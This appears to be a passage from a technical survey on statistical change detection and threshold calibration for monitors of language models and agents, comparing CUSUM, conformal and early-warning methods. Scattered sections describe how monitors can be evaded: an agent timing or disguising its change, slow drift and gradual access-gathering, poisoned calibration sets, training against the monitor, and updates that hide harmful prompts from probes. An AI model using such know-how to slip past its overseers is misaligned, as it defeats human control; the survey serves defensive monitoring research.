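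With ρ = 1%, a long stretch without flags lowers p to about 1.7% and no further, since the agent could always change at the next step. This floor has much the same effect as CUSUM's reset. Four flags in a row then raise p to 18%, 65%, 94% and 99.2% in turn. Shiryaev proved that raising the alarm when p reaches a fixed threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of alarming before the change. A threshold of 99% keeps that probability at 1% or less.

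Shiryaev's version needs an estimate of ρ, which a company can make only if it has seen enough changes. It also assumes that every run changes eventually, so its false-alarm probability is not the share of healthy runs that raise an alarm.

Veeravalli and Banerjee report Moustakides's interpretation of Lorden's worst case as an opponent who sees the same record as the monitor and uses it to choose when the change begins. In Shiryaev's version, the start time follows a fixed distribution. An agent that could read its monitor's log would be an opponent of Lorden's kind. However, Lorden's guarantee covers only the timing of the change. The theory treats the agent's behaviour after the change as fixed, but a real opponent could choose actions that look healthy.

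### Short tasks and services that never stop

If a company's agents perform 20-step tasks, one false alarm per 1,000 steps means a false alarm in about 2% of healthy runs. The rate per run is the better measure here, because each interrupted task annoys one user and the next task starts afresh.

For a service that never stops, the false-alarm rate per run is useless because any CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, making the rate 100%. The operator needs to know how often false alarms will occur. If the service produces one step per second, a mean of 1,000 steps between false alarms is one every 17 minutes on average. Reducing that to one every 30 days requires a threshold of h = 14.8 and results in a detection delay of about 27 steps. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a comparison of detectors for deployed models, uses a similarly practical measure, the number of days out of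 30 with a false alarm.

Mistaking a false-alarm rate per token for a rate per answer can make a monitor look much better than it is. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) calculates that for answers of about 120 tokens, a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer requires a rate near 0.01% per token. His main results allow one false alarm per 100 tokens. If those alarms came at random, about 70% of clean answers of that length would contain at least one. The alarms may come in clusters, which would lower that share, but it is probably still far above 1%.

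### When nobody knows what the change will look like

If a CUSUM is designed for a 40% flag rate but the changed agent's rate is only 15%, its score tends to fall, much as the bettor in the previous section tended to lose. In a CUSUM designed for 15%, each flag adds 1.10 to the score and each unflagged step subtracts 0.11. With h = ln 1000, this version takes about 98 steps to detect a change to 15% and 19 steps to detect a change to 40%, only about six steps longer than the CUSUM designed for 40%. Designing for the smallest change worth catching is therefore a sensible default.

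Veeravalli and Banerjee describe two more flexible methods. The generalised likelihood ratio test tries every possible onset with every possible flag rate and uses the combination that best fits the record. A mixture test averages over the possible rates instead. When false alarms are very rare, both are about as fast as a CUSUM set to the true rate. But neither has a simple running update, so the monitor has to store the record and search it again after each step. Lai showed that searching only a window of recent steps can be enough.

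Most monitors produce a risk score, not a likelihood ratio. A score that is always positive would push W up in healthy runs too, so the monitor first subtracts a constant, usually halfway between the average scores before and after a change. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that even an average of exactly zero before the change is too high, because W can then reach the limit without any change. With such a score, e^h no longer bounds the false alarms, and the company has to set the limit from healthy runs.

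The healthy distribution may be unknown as well. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical CUSUM is impractical for the text that generative AI systems take in and produce, because it requires knowing or assuming the pre-change distribution. The paper instead proposes a betting strategy that learns from past observations how the data may have shifted. Betting can be slower, though. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test raised no false alarms, but its detection delay was 20% longer than a conventional detector's.

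### Hallucinations as a change within an answer

There seem to be few applications to language models, and the main ones date from 2026. Itkin's is the closest to the theory. He treats the first made-up token in an answer as the onset, and tests detectors on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinations. Of these answers, 943 contain at least one hallucination.

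The detectors read 33 measurements per token, such as the probability that the model gave it. Itkin estimates that these carry D ≈ 3.5 of evidence per token, so the shortest possible delay at one false alarm per 100 tokens is ln 100/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The actual detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Mean delay if detected | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier with a threshold | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
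| Nonlinear classifier with a threshold | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

CUSUM has the shortest delay but also the lowest recall, and it may be fast partly because it detects only the easy cases. If each missed hallucination counts as a delay to the end of the answer, the average delay is between 56 and 66 tokens. Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from scoring each token better. Adding up the evidence across tokens shortened the delay by only about 4.5 tokens.

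Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score, which carries only 0.78 of evidence per token instead of 3.5. The theory also assumes that a change is permanent, but the average hallucinated passage is only about 11 tokens long, so it may end before a typical alarm.

### CUSUM on agent telemetry

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applies CUSUM to agents and uses only healthy runs for training. A small network predicts the telemetry of the next step, and its prediction error measures how surprising the step is. Separate CUSUMs add up the surprise in the agent's text, in its uncertainty about tokens and in its actions, and the highest of the three determines the alarm. The data consist of 2,823 runs with four models. In most of the tests Dubey inserted the failures deliberately, so their onsets are known:

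| Inserted failure | Recall, lowest to highest dataset |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive loops | 48–100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0–20% |

The monitor needs time after the onset to detect a change. When at least nine steps remained, its recall was 40 percentage points higher than that of a detector without memory, but with three steps or fewer the advantage was 9 points. This agrees with the theory, since a sum of weak evidence takes time to reach a strict limit. Many real failures end too soon for the sum to reach it. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs that other researchers built, 61% of failures were over within three steps of the onset. On these runs, the monitor detected 4.8% of failing runs when its false-alarm rate was limited to 5%, which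 is no better than raising alarms at random.

It also has to learn what is normal for each agent separately. After calibration on Qwen2.5-7B, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs by Llama-3.1-8B. Recalibrating it on Llama-3.1-8B restored most of its ability to rank runs, raising its AUROC from .527 to .885. A company would have to recalibrate it after every major update.

Simple checks did better than the CUSUM monitor where they applied. On tasks that end in a calculated total, a program that recomputed the total from the tool results caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The CUSUM monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms.

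### Signals that stay calm during a failure

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested CUSUM and four other change detectors on 100-turn conversations. The model had to track something that changed, such as a warehouse's stock, and every turn had one correct answer. When the model could see the whole conversation, its accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns.

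No detector gave a reliable early warning across models. The quality signals available without the correct answer included coherence (whether the reasoning contradicted itself) and the similarity of repeated answers. Coherence fell much less than accuracy, and similarity rose. A model that has settled on the wrong stock figure can reason from it quite consistently, so these signals give CUSUM little evidence to add up. In the main setting, the detectors also used averages over 20 turns, so they had no value to work with until turn 20, when most of the accuracy had already been lost.

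### Slow drift

CUSUM theory describes a sudden jump from one fixed behaviour to another. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model's behaviour may keep changing after the change begins. If the change is gradual, even its starting point is hard to define.

Suppose the flag rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point every ten steps. A CUSUM set up to detect a rate of 40% doesn't start to trend upward until the flag rate passes 18%, which takes about 130 steps. One set up for 15% starts to trend upward at about 9%, after roughly 40 steps. Setting it up for small changes helps with a gradual rise like this one, but delays alarms for large changes.

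This works only if individual steps contain some evidence of the change. In Dubey's tests, every monitor that measured how surprising each step was missed slow goal drift, because each step was predictable from the ones before it. Only a measure of consistency across the whole run detected the drift, and only weakly. The agents Arora described, which gradually acquire tools and access, could evade detection in the same way.

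Regular recalibration can make the problem worse. If a company keeps updating its baseline for healthy behaviour from recent runs, the baseline absorbs slow drift and the monitor stops detecting it. A fixed reference avoids this. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses one to monitor a language-model judge that scores a company's product. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge's supplier has changed the judge. The judge therefore keeps re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled items, which changes in the product cannot affect, and a betting test checks for changes in the gap between its scores and the labels.

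The test detected an unannounced change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, in all 60 runs. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit but caught the change only 8% of the time. Li also tried repeating an ordinary significance test on a moving window, which he describes as the usual industry practice. This method raised false alarms on 75% of streams with no change, and in the 60 runs with a real change, 16 of its alarms came before the change.

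## Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms to a stated rate

The moving-window test in Li's experiment raised so many false alarms because it checked the same stream repeatedly, and each check added another chance of a false alarm. A monitor that compares a risk score with a threshold after every step has the same problem.

### Fifty chances to be wrong

If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 independent steps, the share of healthy runs it interrupts is

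1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

Real scores are rarely independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the false-alarm rate per run can then lie anywhere between the rate per step and the sum of the rates over all steps, here between 1% and 50%. It is near 1% if the false alarms fall on the same few runs, and near 50% if no run has more than one. A company that knows only the rate per step therefore can't tell how many runs its monitor will interrupt, and more data on single steps won't help.

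The company could allow a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per step, which keeps the rate per run at or below 5% however the steps depend on one another. But if false alarms cluster, the actual rate may be close to 0.1% per run, and the monitor will miss failures that a lower threshold would have caught.

### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

Suppose that 10% of runs fail and that, at every step, a perfectly calibrated score is 0.9 for 5% of runs and about 0.06 for the rest. At each step, one in ten of the runs scoring 0.9 is healthy, which is 0.5% of all runs, or 0.56% of healthy runs. If the healthy runs that score 0.9 are chosen at random, independently at each step, a monitor that stops any run scoring at least 0.9 will stop 24% of healthy runs within 50 steps. Even if it also stops every failing run, about two-thirds of the runs it stops are healthy.

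An ideal score would do much better, because it would take account of earlier high scores that came to nothing. If the score is the true probability of failure given the whole prefix, a threshold of c keeps the false-alarm rate to at most

b(1 − c) / [c(1 − b)],

where b is the base rate. In the example this is 1.2%. But the limit depends on the base rate, and would be 7.4% if 40% of runs failed. Calibration at individual steps also doesn't show whether a score is close to this ideal. When Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated their verifiers' scores and used the permitted false-alarm rate as a cutoff, the actual rate still exceeded it on some datasets.

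### One number for each run

A run raises an alarm if and only if its highest score passes the threshold. To control the false alarm rate per run, a company can therefore record only the highest score from each healthy calibration run. A run checked fifty times then yields one number, and it no longer matters how the steps depend on one another.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) allows the steps within an agent's run to influence one another in any way, but it requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that a new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs.

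PrefixGuard sets its threshold from these highest scores, but on one benchmark it raised more false alarms than intended. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes the general danger that a setting that looks best on a limited sample may owe part of its success to chance. A guarantee therefore needs a margin for sampling error.

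### Three ways to add a margin

Suppose the company has 100 healthy calibration runs and will accept a false-alarm rate of α = 5%. Conformal risk control works as follows:

1. Record the highest risk score of each of the n healthy runs.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the runs whose highest score is above it. Call this number k.
3. Use the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next run as a false alarm. With 100 runs, k can be at most 4, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. A new healthy run is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, and it raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top five. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 5/101, or just under 5%.

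This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected, but the company will collect only one. With 100 runs in that set, there is a 44% chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and about a 2% chance that it is above 10%.

An upper confidence bound gives a stronger promise. The true false-alarm rate stays at or below α for all but a share δ of possible calibration sets. The first two steps are the same, and then:

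3. For each threshold, find the highest true rate that is still plausible given the count, meaning that a count this low would occur with a probability of δ.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which this bound is at most α.

With δ = 0.1, the company may allow one false alarm among its 100 runs, so it sets the threshold at the second-highest score. If the true rate were 5%, one or no false alarms would occur 4% of the time, which is within δ. Two or fewer would occur 12% of the time, which exceeds it.

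E-valuator uses an order statistic, which is a value at a chosen position in a sorted list:

1. Set aside healthy runs that played no part in training the score.
2. Sort their highest scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the first position j for which a binomial count with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least j with a probability of no more than δ.
4. Use the score at position j as the threshold. If no position qualifies, set the threshold to infinity, so that the monitor never raises an alarm.

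With 100 runs, position 99 is the first to qualify, which is again the second-highest score. The two methods agree because they solve the same binomial problem. The confidence bound is more flexible because it can also control a graded loss, such as how disruptive each interruption is.

On average, the false-alarm rate is at most α + δ. E-valuator therefore sets α to 90% of the rate the user asks for and δ to the other 10%.

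### How many healthy runs each method needs

Every method has a minimum sample below which no finite threshold qualifies. For conformal risk control, the condition is 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. For the other two, it is (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Conformal risk control | Other two, δ = 0.1 | Other two, δ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
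| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

E-valuator's own split needs more, with 116 healthy runs for a 5% rate and 765 for 1%.

With the minimum number of healthy calibration runs, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one odd run can push it far too high. One of Gao's tests used a probe to recognise high-stakes prompts. With only 69 negative examples and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold had to be the highest of their scores. The actual false-alarm rate was 1%, and the probe caught only half of the high-stakes prompts. More data allows a lower threshold. With 1,000 healthy runs and δ = 0.1, about 40 of them may raise an alarm.

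The runs also have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten runs. Gao's tests on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of browser tasks, had healthy calibration runs from only 23 task templates. That was too few for a false-alarm limit of 5% or even 10% at δ = 0.05, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and its false-alarm rate of zero could be mistaken for good performance.

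None of these methods guarantees any recall. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in tool results can hijack an agent. But at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed those instructions.

A company that cares more about missed failures can calibrate the threshold on failing runs instead. Nineteen failing runs are enough for an average recall of at least 95%, but this method doesn't control the false-alarm rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested it on mathematical solutions in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, and recall stayed at the promised level. They write that E-valuator can't guarantee recall, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that it could if the roles of failing and successful runs were swapped.

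### A single threshold against E-valuator

In their main experiment, Schirmer and colleagues test whether E-valuator's added complexity is worthwhile. They compare two versions of E-valuator with two monitors that apply a single threshold to the raw score, one set by conformal risk control and the other by a confidence bound. The "anytime" version of E-valuator raises an alarm when the estimated likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, and the "PAC" version uses the order-statistic threshold. All four monitors receive the same scores and calibration runs.

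| Data | What the monitor reads | Source of the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Step-by-step solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% correct) and Mistral-7B (26% correct) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process-reward model |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Conversations in which people try to get harmful answers from a model | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |
| FineHarm | Single answers, token by token | A small model trained on this dataset |

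False alarms stayed within the permitted rate except with the anytime version on Mistral's solutions, which exceeded the limit at permitted rates of 5% and 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues had already found this weakness of estimated likelihood ratios in a similar rule.

No method had the highest recall on every dataset. On MATH, the anytime version had the highest recall when the permitted false-alarm rate was low, but partly because it exceeded that rate. The PAC version and the confidence bound had about the same recall, and conformal risk control caught more than the confidence bound because its margin is smaller. The PAC version had the highest recall on the red-teaming conversations, and the two simple thresholds had the highest on FineHarm.

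The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the classifier had been trained on the same kind of data, but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming conversations.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried a score that takes almost no computation: the lowest log-probability Mistral assigned to any token in each step of its solutions. At a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, recall was around 50%, compared with over 90% for the process-reward model. Recall fell a lot for all four monitors, so a better stopping rule did not make up for the poorer score.

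### Which one detects failures earlier?

Schirmer and colleagues report that the simple thresholds raise their alarms earlier than E-valuator on all the datasets, and about halfway through a solution on MATH. But in Sadhuka and colleagues' own MATH test, E-valuator needed fewer steps than any of its rivals, including a single threshold set by the same order-statistic procedure.

The two papers measure delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues count from the start of the run to the alarm, as a fraction of the run's length, and average only over the failing runs that each monitor caught. This can make a better monitor look slower. Suppose there are four failing runs of ten steps each:

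| | Alarms at steps | Delay, caught runs only | Delay, missed runs count as 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor A | 3, 3, missed, missed | 30% | 65% |
| Monitor B | 3, 3, 9, 9 | 60% | 60% |

Monitor B matches A on the first two runs and also catches the other two, but its delay is twice as long by the first measure. Catching more runs may likewise explain part of E-valuator's longer delay on the red-teaming conversations, where the PAC version caught the most failing runs. It does not explain the FineHarm result well, because the simple thresholds had both higher recall and a shorter delay there.

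The two papers may also disagree because they used different verifiers. Adding up several scores can help a great deal when each one is weak, but it helps little when the verifier is strong enough to reveal the failure with a single score. Ties may also have made the raw scores less useful in E-valuator's tests. On HotpotQA, the verifier wrote its probabilities as text, so many runs probably shared the same highest score, and a threshold cannot separate tied runs. That would fit with the single threshold's false alarm rate there, which was 12% when 40% was allowed.

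Neither paper shows which method is faster. A fair test would give both monitors the same actual false-alarm rate and count every missed run at its full length. Until that test is done, a single threshold with a proper margin is the sensible default when the score is good, because it doesn't need extra classifiers or training data for every possible step.

### Limiting the accuracy lost by stopping early

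Some monitors stop reading a run once they can classify it as healthy with enough confidence, for instance to save calls to an expensive judge. Stopping early can produce a wrong verdict where reading the full run would have produced the right one. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets a limit on the share of cases in which this happens, called the accuracy gap.

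Cases where the early verdict was right and the later one wrong do not reduce the gap. On the Crop dataset, stopping early lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, from 67.3% to 60.8%, but the gap was 8.6%. The gap also excludes cases where both verdicts are wrong, so a bad classifier can have a small gap.

The simpler method starts with the strictest confidence threshold and lowers it in small steps. At each step, it uses a binomial test on the calibration data to check whether the gap is convincingly below α. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance, trying many thresholds does not weaken the guarantee.

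This controls the gap only on average, so the errors can pile up among the sequences that stop first. Ringel and colleagues therefore developed a second method, which keeps the gap below α among all sequences that have stopped by step t, for every t:

1. On half of the calibration data, choose a separate threshold for each step, starting with the first. Make each as low as possible while the observed gap among the sequences stopped so far is at most α.
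2. On the other half, begin with a rule that may stop only at the last step, and then allow earlier and earlier stops.
3. After each extension, test the gap for every possible cutoff t. Keep the last version that passes all the tests.

With α = 10% and δ = 1%, the two methods gave these results:

| Dataset | Method | Gap, earliest 20% of stops | Gap, all | Fraction read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
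| ElectricDevices | Average | 11.7% | 7.9% | .47 |
| ElectricDevices | By stopping time | 3.0% | 7.5% | .55 |
| Crop | Average | 17.1% | 8.6% | .58 |
| Crop | By stopping time | 5.7% | 7.9% | .45 |

On Crop, the stricter method even stopped sooner than the simpler one, because it can use a different threshold at each step. But it was much slower on a reading test in which a language model answered questions about long texts, using 83% of the text on average, compared with 48% for the simpler method.

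False alarms can cluster in the same way. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% may raise most of its false alarms in the first few steps, when it has very little data. The three threshold methods do not prevent this.

### After a model update

All these guarantees assume that future runs resemble the calibration runs, and a new version of the model can break that assumption. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe. In 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

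AUROC changed by no more than .0058 in any of these tests. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same while many more harmless prompts cross the threshold, so AUROC, the usual check after an update, doesn't detect the rise in false alarms. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced a probe's AUROC by .05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, while compressing the model's weights did so in at most about 3%. Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to their 18 tests, and none were flagged.

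Checking the false-alarm rate directly works far better than checking AUROC. Shire and Kim estimated the new rate from the average and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts. Across the layers of the models in the first half of their study, this flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for the AUROC check, and cleared 90% of the other cases. Recalculating the threshold on the stored prompts brought the rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

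Recalibrating the threshold is harder for agents, because old runs only show how the previous version behaved. A company has to run the new version on a set of tasks and have somebody confirm which runs are healthy. It should also let some test runs continue in a sandbox after an alarm, to see how they end.

### When the work changes

The false-alarm rate counts only healthy runs, so it depends on the mix of those runs but not on the base rate of anomalies. Suppose a monitor interrupts 2% of healthy coding runs and 32% of healthy browsing runs. If browsing makes up a tenth of the healthy runs, the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. If browsing grows to half, the rate rises to 17%, even though the agent and the monitor are the same.

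Something similar may have happened in Gao's AgentDojo test, where calibration and test runs used different tasks. The thresholds were meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate, but the three main monitors had actual rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. If both sets of runs had come from the same source, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%.

Changing only the prompt can push the error rate above its stated limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a model answers only when it is confident, with an error limit of 10%. Asking the model to reason first raised the error rate to 20.3%, while wording the prompt more formally had almost no effect. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples lowered the error rate from 20.3% to 6.7%.

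Opoku and Banahene give more weight to the calibration runs that most resemble the current work. The price is a smaller effective sample,

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If 10 of 100 runs have a weight of 1 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.05, the effective sample size is about 21, well below the 45 required for a 5% limit at δ = 0.1.

Other attempts have reduced the problem without removing it. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies language models' tool calls, reports that continual recalibration roughly halved the violations when the detector had become very noisy, but the guarantee does not cover tools missing from the calibration data. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), the best rules still broke a 10% limit in 2 or 3 of 27 tests. The rule with the fewest violations set one threshold on ordinary data and another on deliberately shifted data, then used the stricter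 one.

A company can also monitor whether its guarantee still holds, but detecting a failure takes time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with a model's own estimates. In a question-answering test, the error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a similar method that didn't use the model's estimates.

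### Wrong labels and reused data

Labelling errors can push the threshold too high or too low. If reviewers overlook a failing run and label it healthy, its high score raises the threshold, which reduces correct alarms as well as false ones. With 100 calibration runs, a 5% limit and δ = 0.1, two overlooked failures can be enough to determine the threshold. If reviewers instead label odd but healthy runs as failing, the calibration set loses its highest scores, and the threshold ends up too low to keep false alarms within the stated limit.

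An attacker can raise the threshold by adding harmful prompts to the calibration set. Shire and Kim planted high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 supposedly harmless ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about ten prompts may score above the threshold, and ten planted prompts can account for all of them. After recalibration on this set, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Using the same calibration runs to choose between monitors also weakens the guarantee. If a company calibrates 20 monitors with δ = 0.1 and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds its permitted rate can be as high as 88%, and the monitor that looks best may be one that does. The company can divide δ by 20, which requires more healthy runs, or choose the monitor first and set its threshold on fresh runs.

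### Training against the monitor

If developers train a system to keep its risk score low, the false-alarm rate may stay within its limit or even fall, because healthy runs score lower. But the system can also learn to keep the scores of failing runs below the threshold, and the guarantee doesn't prevent this. A low alarm rate would then look reassuring even though the monitor was missing failures.

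Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and tries to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe. The attack worked for one of the three categories they tried, in three of five attempts, and neither the AUROC check nor the estimated false-alarm rate revealed it. A test on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories did reveal it, but they added that test only after seeing the attack succeed.

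## Measuring whether alarms come early enough

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that correct alarms arrive in time. Most of the usual quality measures don't account for timing.

Suppose a company tests two monitors on 100 failing and 100 healthy runs. Every failing run has 20 steps and an onset at step 9, as in the billing example. Each monitor raises an alarm in 90 of the failing runs and 10 of the healthy ones.

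| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Alarm in failing runs | Step 9, the login | Step 20, the final report |
| Detection delay | 0 steps | 11 steps |

Monitor A raises its alarm before the agent has copied any customer data, while monitor B raises its alarm too late to prevent any of the copying. Both monitors have the same accuracy and F1 because these metrics depend only on which runs raise an alarm. They also have the same AUROC because researchers usually reduce each run to its highest score before ranking the runs, so a peak at step 20 counts as much as a peak at step 9.

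Ranking single steps instead of whole runs doesn't solve the problem. If every step from the onset onward counts as failing, each failing run has 12 failing steps, and a monitor can rank most of them correctly without recognising the first few.

Nor does a high AUROC guarantee good recall at a strict threshold, as Gao's AgentDojo test in the previous section showed.

### Three measures of timing

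*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents 9,429 synthetic coding-agent runs, with the step where the violation begins marked in every failing run. The researchers collected 127 patterns of misbehaviour from their own work with deployed agents, from security databases and from incident reports, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write runs of 3 to 20 steps based on them. For each failing run, the prompt specified the violation and the step at which it should begin. Each failing run is paired with a healthy run in which the agent does the same task properly.

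Felicia and colleagues measure timing in three ways:

- The early intervention rate is the share of detected failing runs in which the alarm comes at the onset or up to three steps later.
- The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the onset to the alarm, with a minus sign for alarms before the onset.
- Tokens saved is the share of a run's tokens, counted from the onset, that come at or after the alarm. This measure leaves out alarms before the onset.

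For the billing run, with steps of equal length, different alarms would score as follows:

| Alarm at step | Counts as early | Gap | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | No | −1 | Left out |
| 9 | Yes | 0 | 100% |
| 11 | Yes | +2 | 83% |
| 12 | Yes | +3 | 75% |
| 15 | No | +6 | 50% |

With a window of three steps, an alarm at step 12 counts as early, although the agent has copied the whole customer table by then. Such a window is reasonable only if little harm can happen within it. The average gap between alarm and onset can also mislead, because alarms before and after the onset cancel out. If a monitor raises half its alarms five steps before the onset and half five steps after, its average gap is zero.

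The main test used 108 failing and 108 healthy runs, based on incident patterns that played no part in developing the monitors:

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Early rate | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | .89 | −0.4 |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | .23 | −5.0 |
| Patterns, with the judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | .40 | −2.7 |
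| 23 kinds of constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | .08 | −5.3 |

The judge usually raised its alarm at exactly the right step. Its timing was close to that of three security engineers, who read 100 failing runs step by step and reached a joint early rate of .92. The patterns were no better timed than alarms at random steps, for which Felicia and colleagues give an early rate of .24. The patterns matched ordinary code, so they went off five steps before the onset on average.

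The figure for random timing may be too low. If the test runs' lengths and onsets are evenly spread, as Felicia and colleagues describe, a random step falls inside the window about 37% of the time. The patterns would then do worse than random timing, unless the test runs were unusually long.

Felicia and colleagues also say that accuracy and F1 hide the difference in timing between the judge and the patterns. These metrics can in principle hide such a difference, as monitors A and B show, but they don't in this test. The judge has an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of .95, compared with 54% and .65 for the patterns, and the two look similar only on recall.

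### Two rule sets and a general claim

Felicia and colleagues conclude from these results that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight. Their evidence is much narrower, because they tried only two rule sets and assembled both themselves. The constraints caught none of the failing runs that involved unauthorised permissions or hijacked computing power, but this may only be because nobody had written a suitable rule.

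The 847 patterns interrupted more than three-quarters of healthy runs, so no operator would use them unchanged. An operator would remove the noisiest patterns until the false-alarm rate was tolerable, then measure recall and timing again. The test didn't measure how well a reduced set would perform.

The comparison also depends heavily on the data. On a larger set of 1,278 paired runs, the order of the false-alarm rates reversed, with 18.6% for the patterns and 36.4% for the judge. The judge's recall fell to 62% and its early rate to .59. Felicia and colleagues explain that they had developed the patterns on the templates behind those runs, which made the healthy runs easy for the patterns. That doesn't explain why the same runs were so much harder for the judge.

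The patterns' timing was poor on both sets, with early rates of .23 and .26, so general-purpose security patterns probably do react to ordinary code long before anything goes wrong. But these results are weak evidence about rules written for one company and one violation, such as an alarm whenever an agent logs in with a person's password. Dubey's program for recomputing totals, described earlier, was a simple rule of this kind and raised no false alarms.

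Real logs may be harder for every monitor. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that their generated runs are cleaner than production logs, and none has more than 20 steps. On the larger set, the judge's early rate was .71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps but .47 for runs of 15 to 20. Part of this drop occurs because a four-step window covers half of an 8-step run but only a fifth of a 20-step run.

### Warnings before a repetition loop

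De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose an evaluation procedure called PREWARN, which treats an alarm before the onset as the best result. It works for any failure with a marked onset:

1. Calibrate the threshold on validation data, for example so that at most 5% of healthy responses raise an alarm.
2. Run the monitor with this threshold on test data and record the first alarm in each response.
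3. Compare the first alarms with the onsets. The early-warning rate is the share of detected failing responses in which the first alarm came before the onset.

De Negri and colleagues tested PREWARN on repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its token limit. Three open models each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. On the main test prompts, 3% to 9% of answers ended in a loop. The onset of a loop is the first token of its first cycle, which comes before a reader could notice any repetition.

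The researchers trained probes on the activations at one layer to react from 256 tokens before the onset, and compared them with six formulas that need no training. One looks only at length, three measure repeated text and two measure how confident the model is in its next token. They also calculated the results of random alarms with the same false-alarm rate. At a 5% limit, the results were:

| | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
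| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looping answers in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC, length rule | .9990 | .9988 | .9995 |
| AUROC, probe | .9994 | .9986 | .9916 |
| Early-warning rate, length rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early-warning rate, random alarms | .25 | .34 | .17 |
| Early-warning rate, best untrained formula | .30 | .36 | .20 |
| Early-warning rate, probe | .66 | .59 | .26 |
| Median first alarm, probe | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before onset | 108 tokens after onset |

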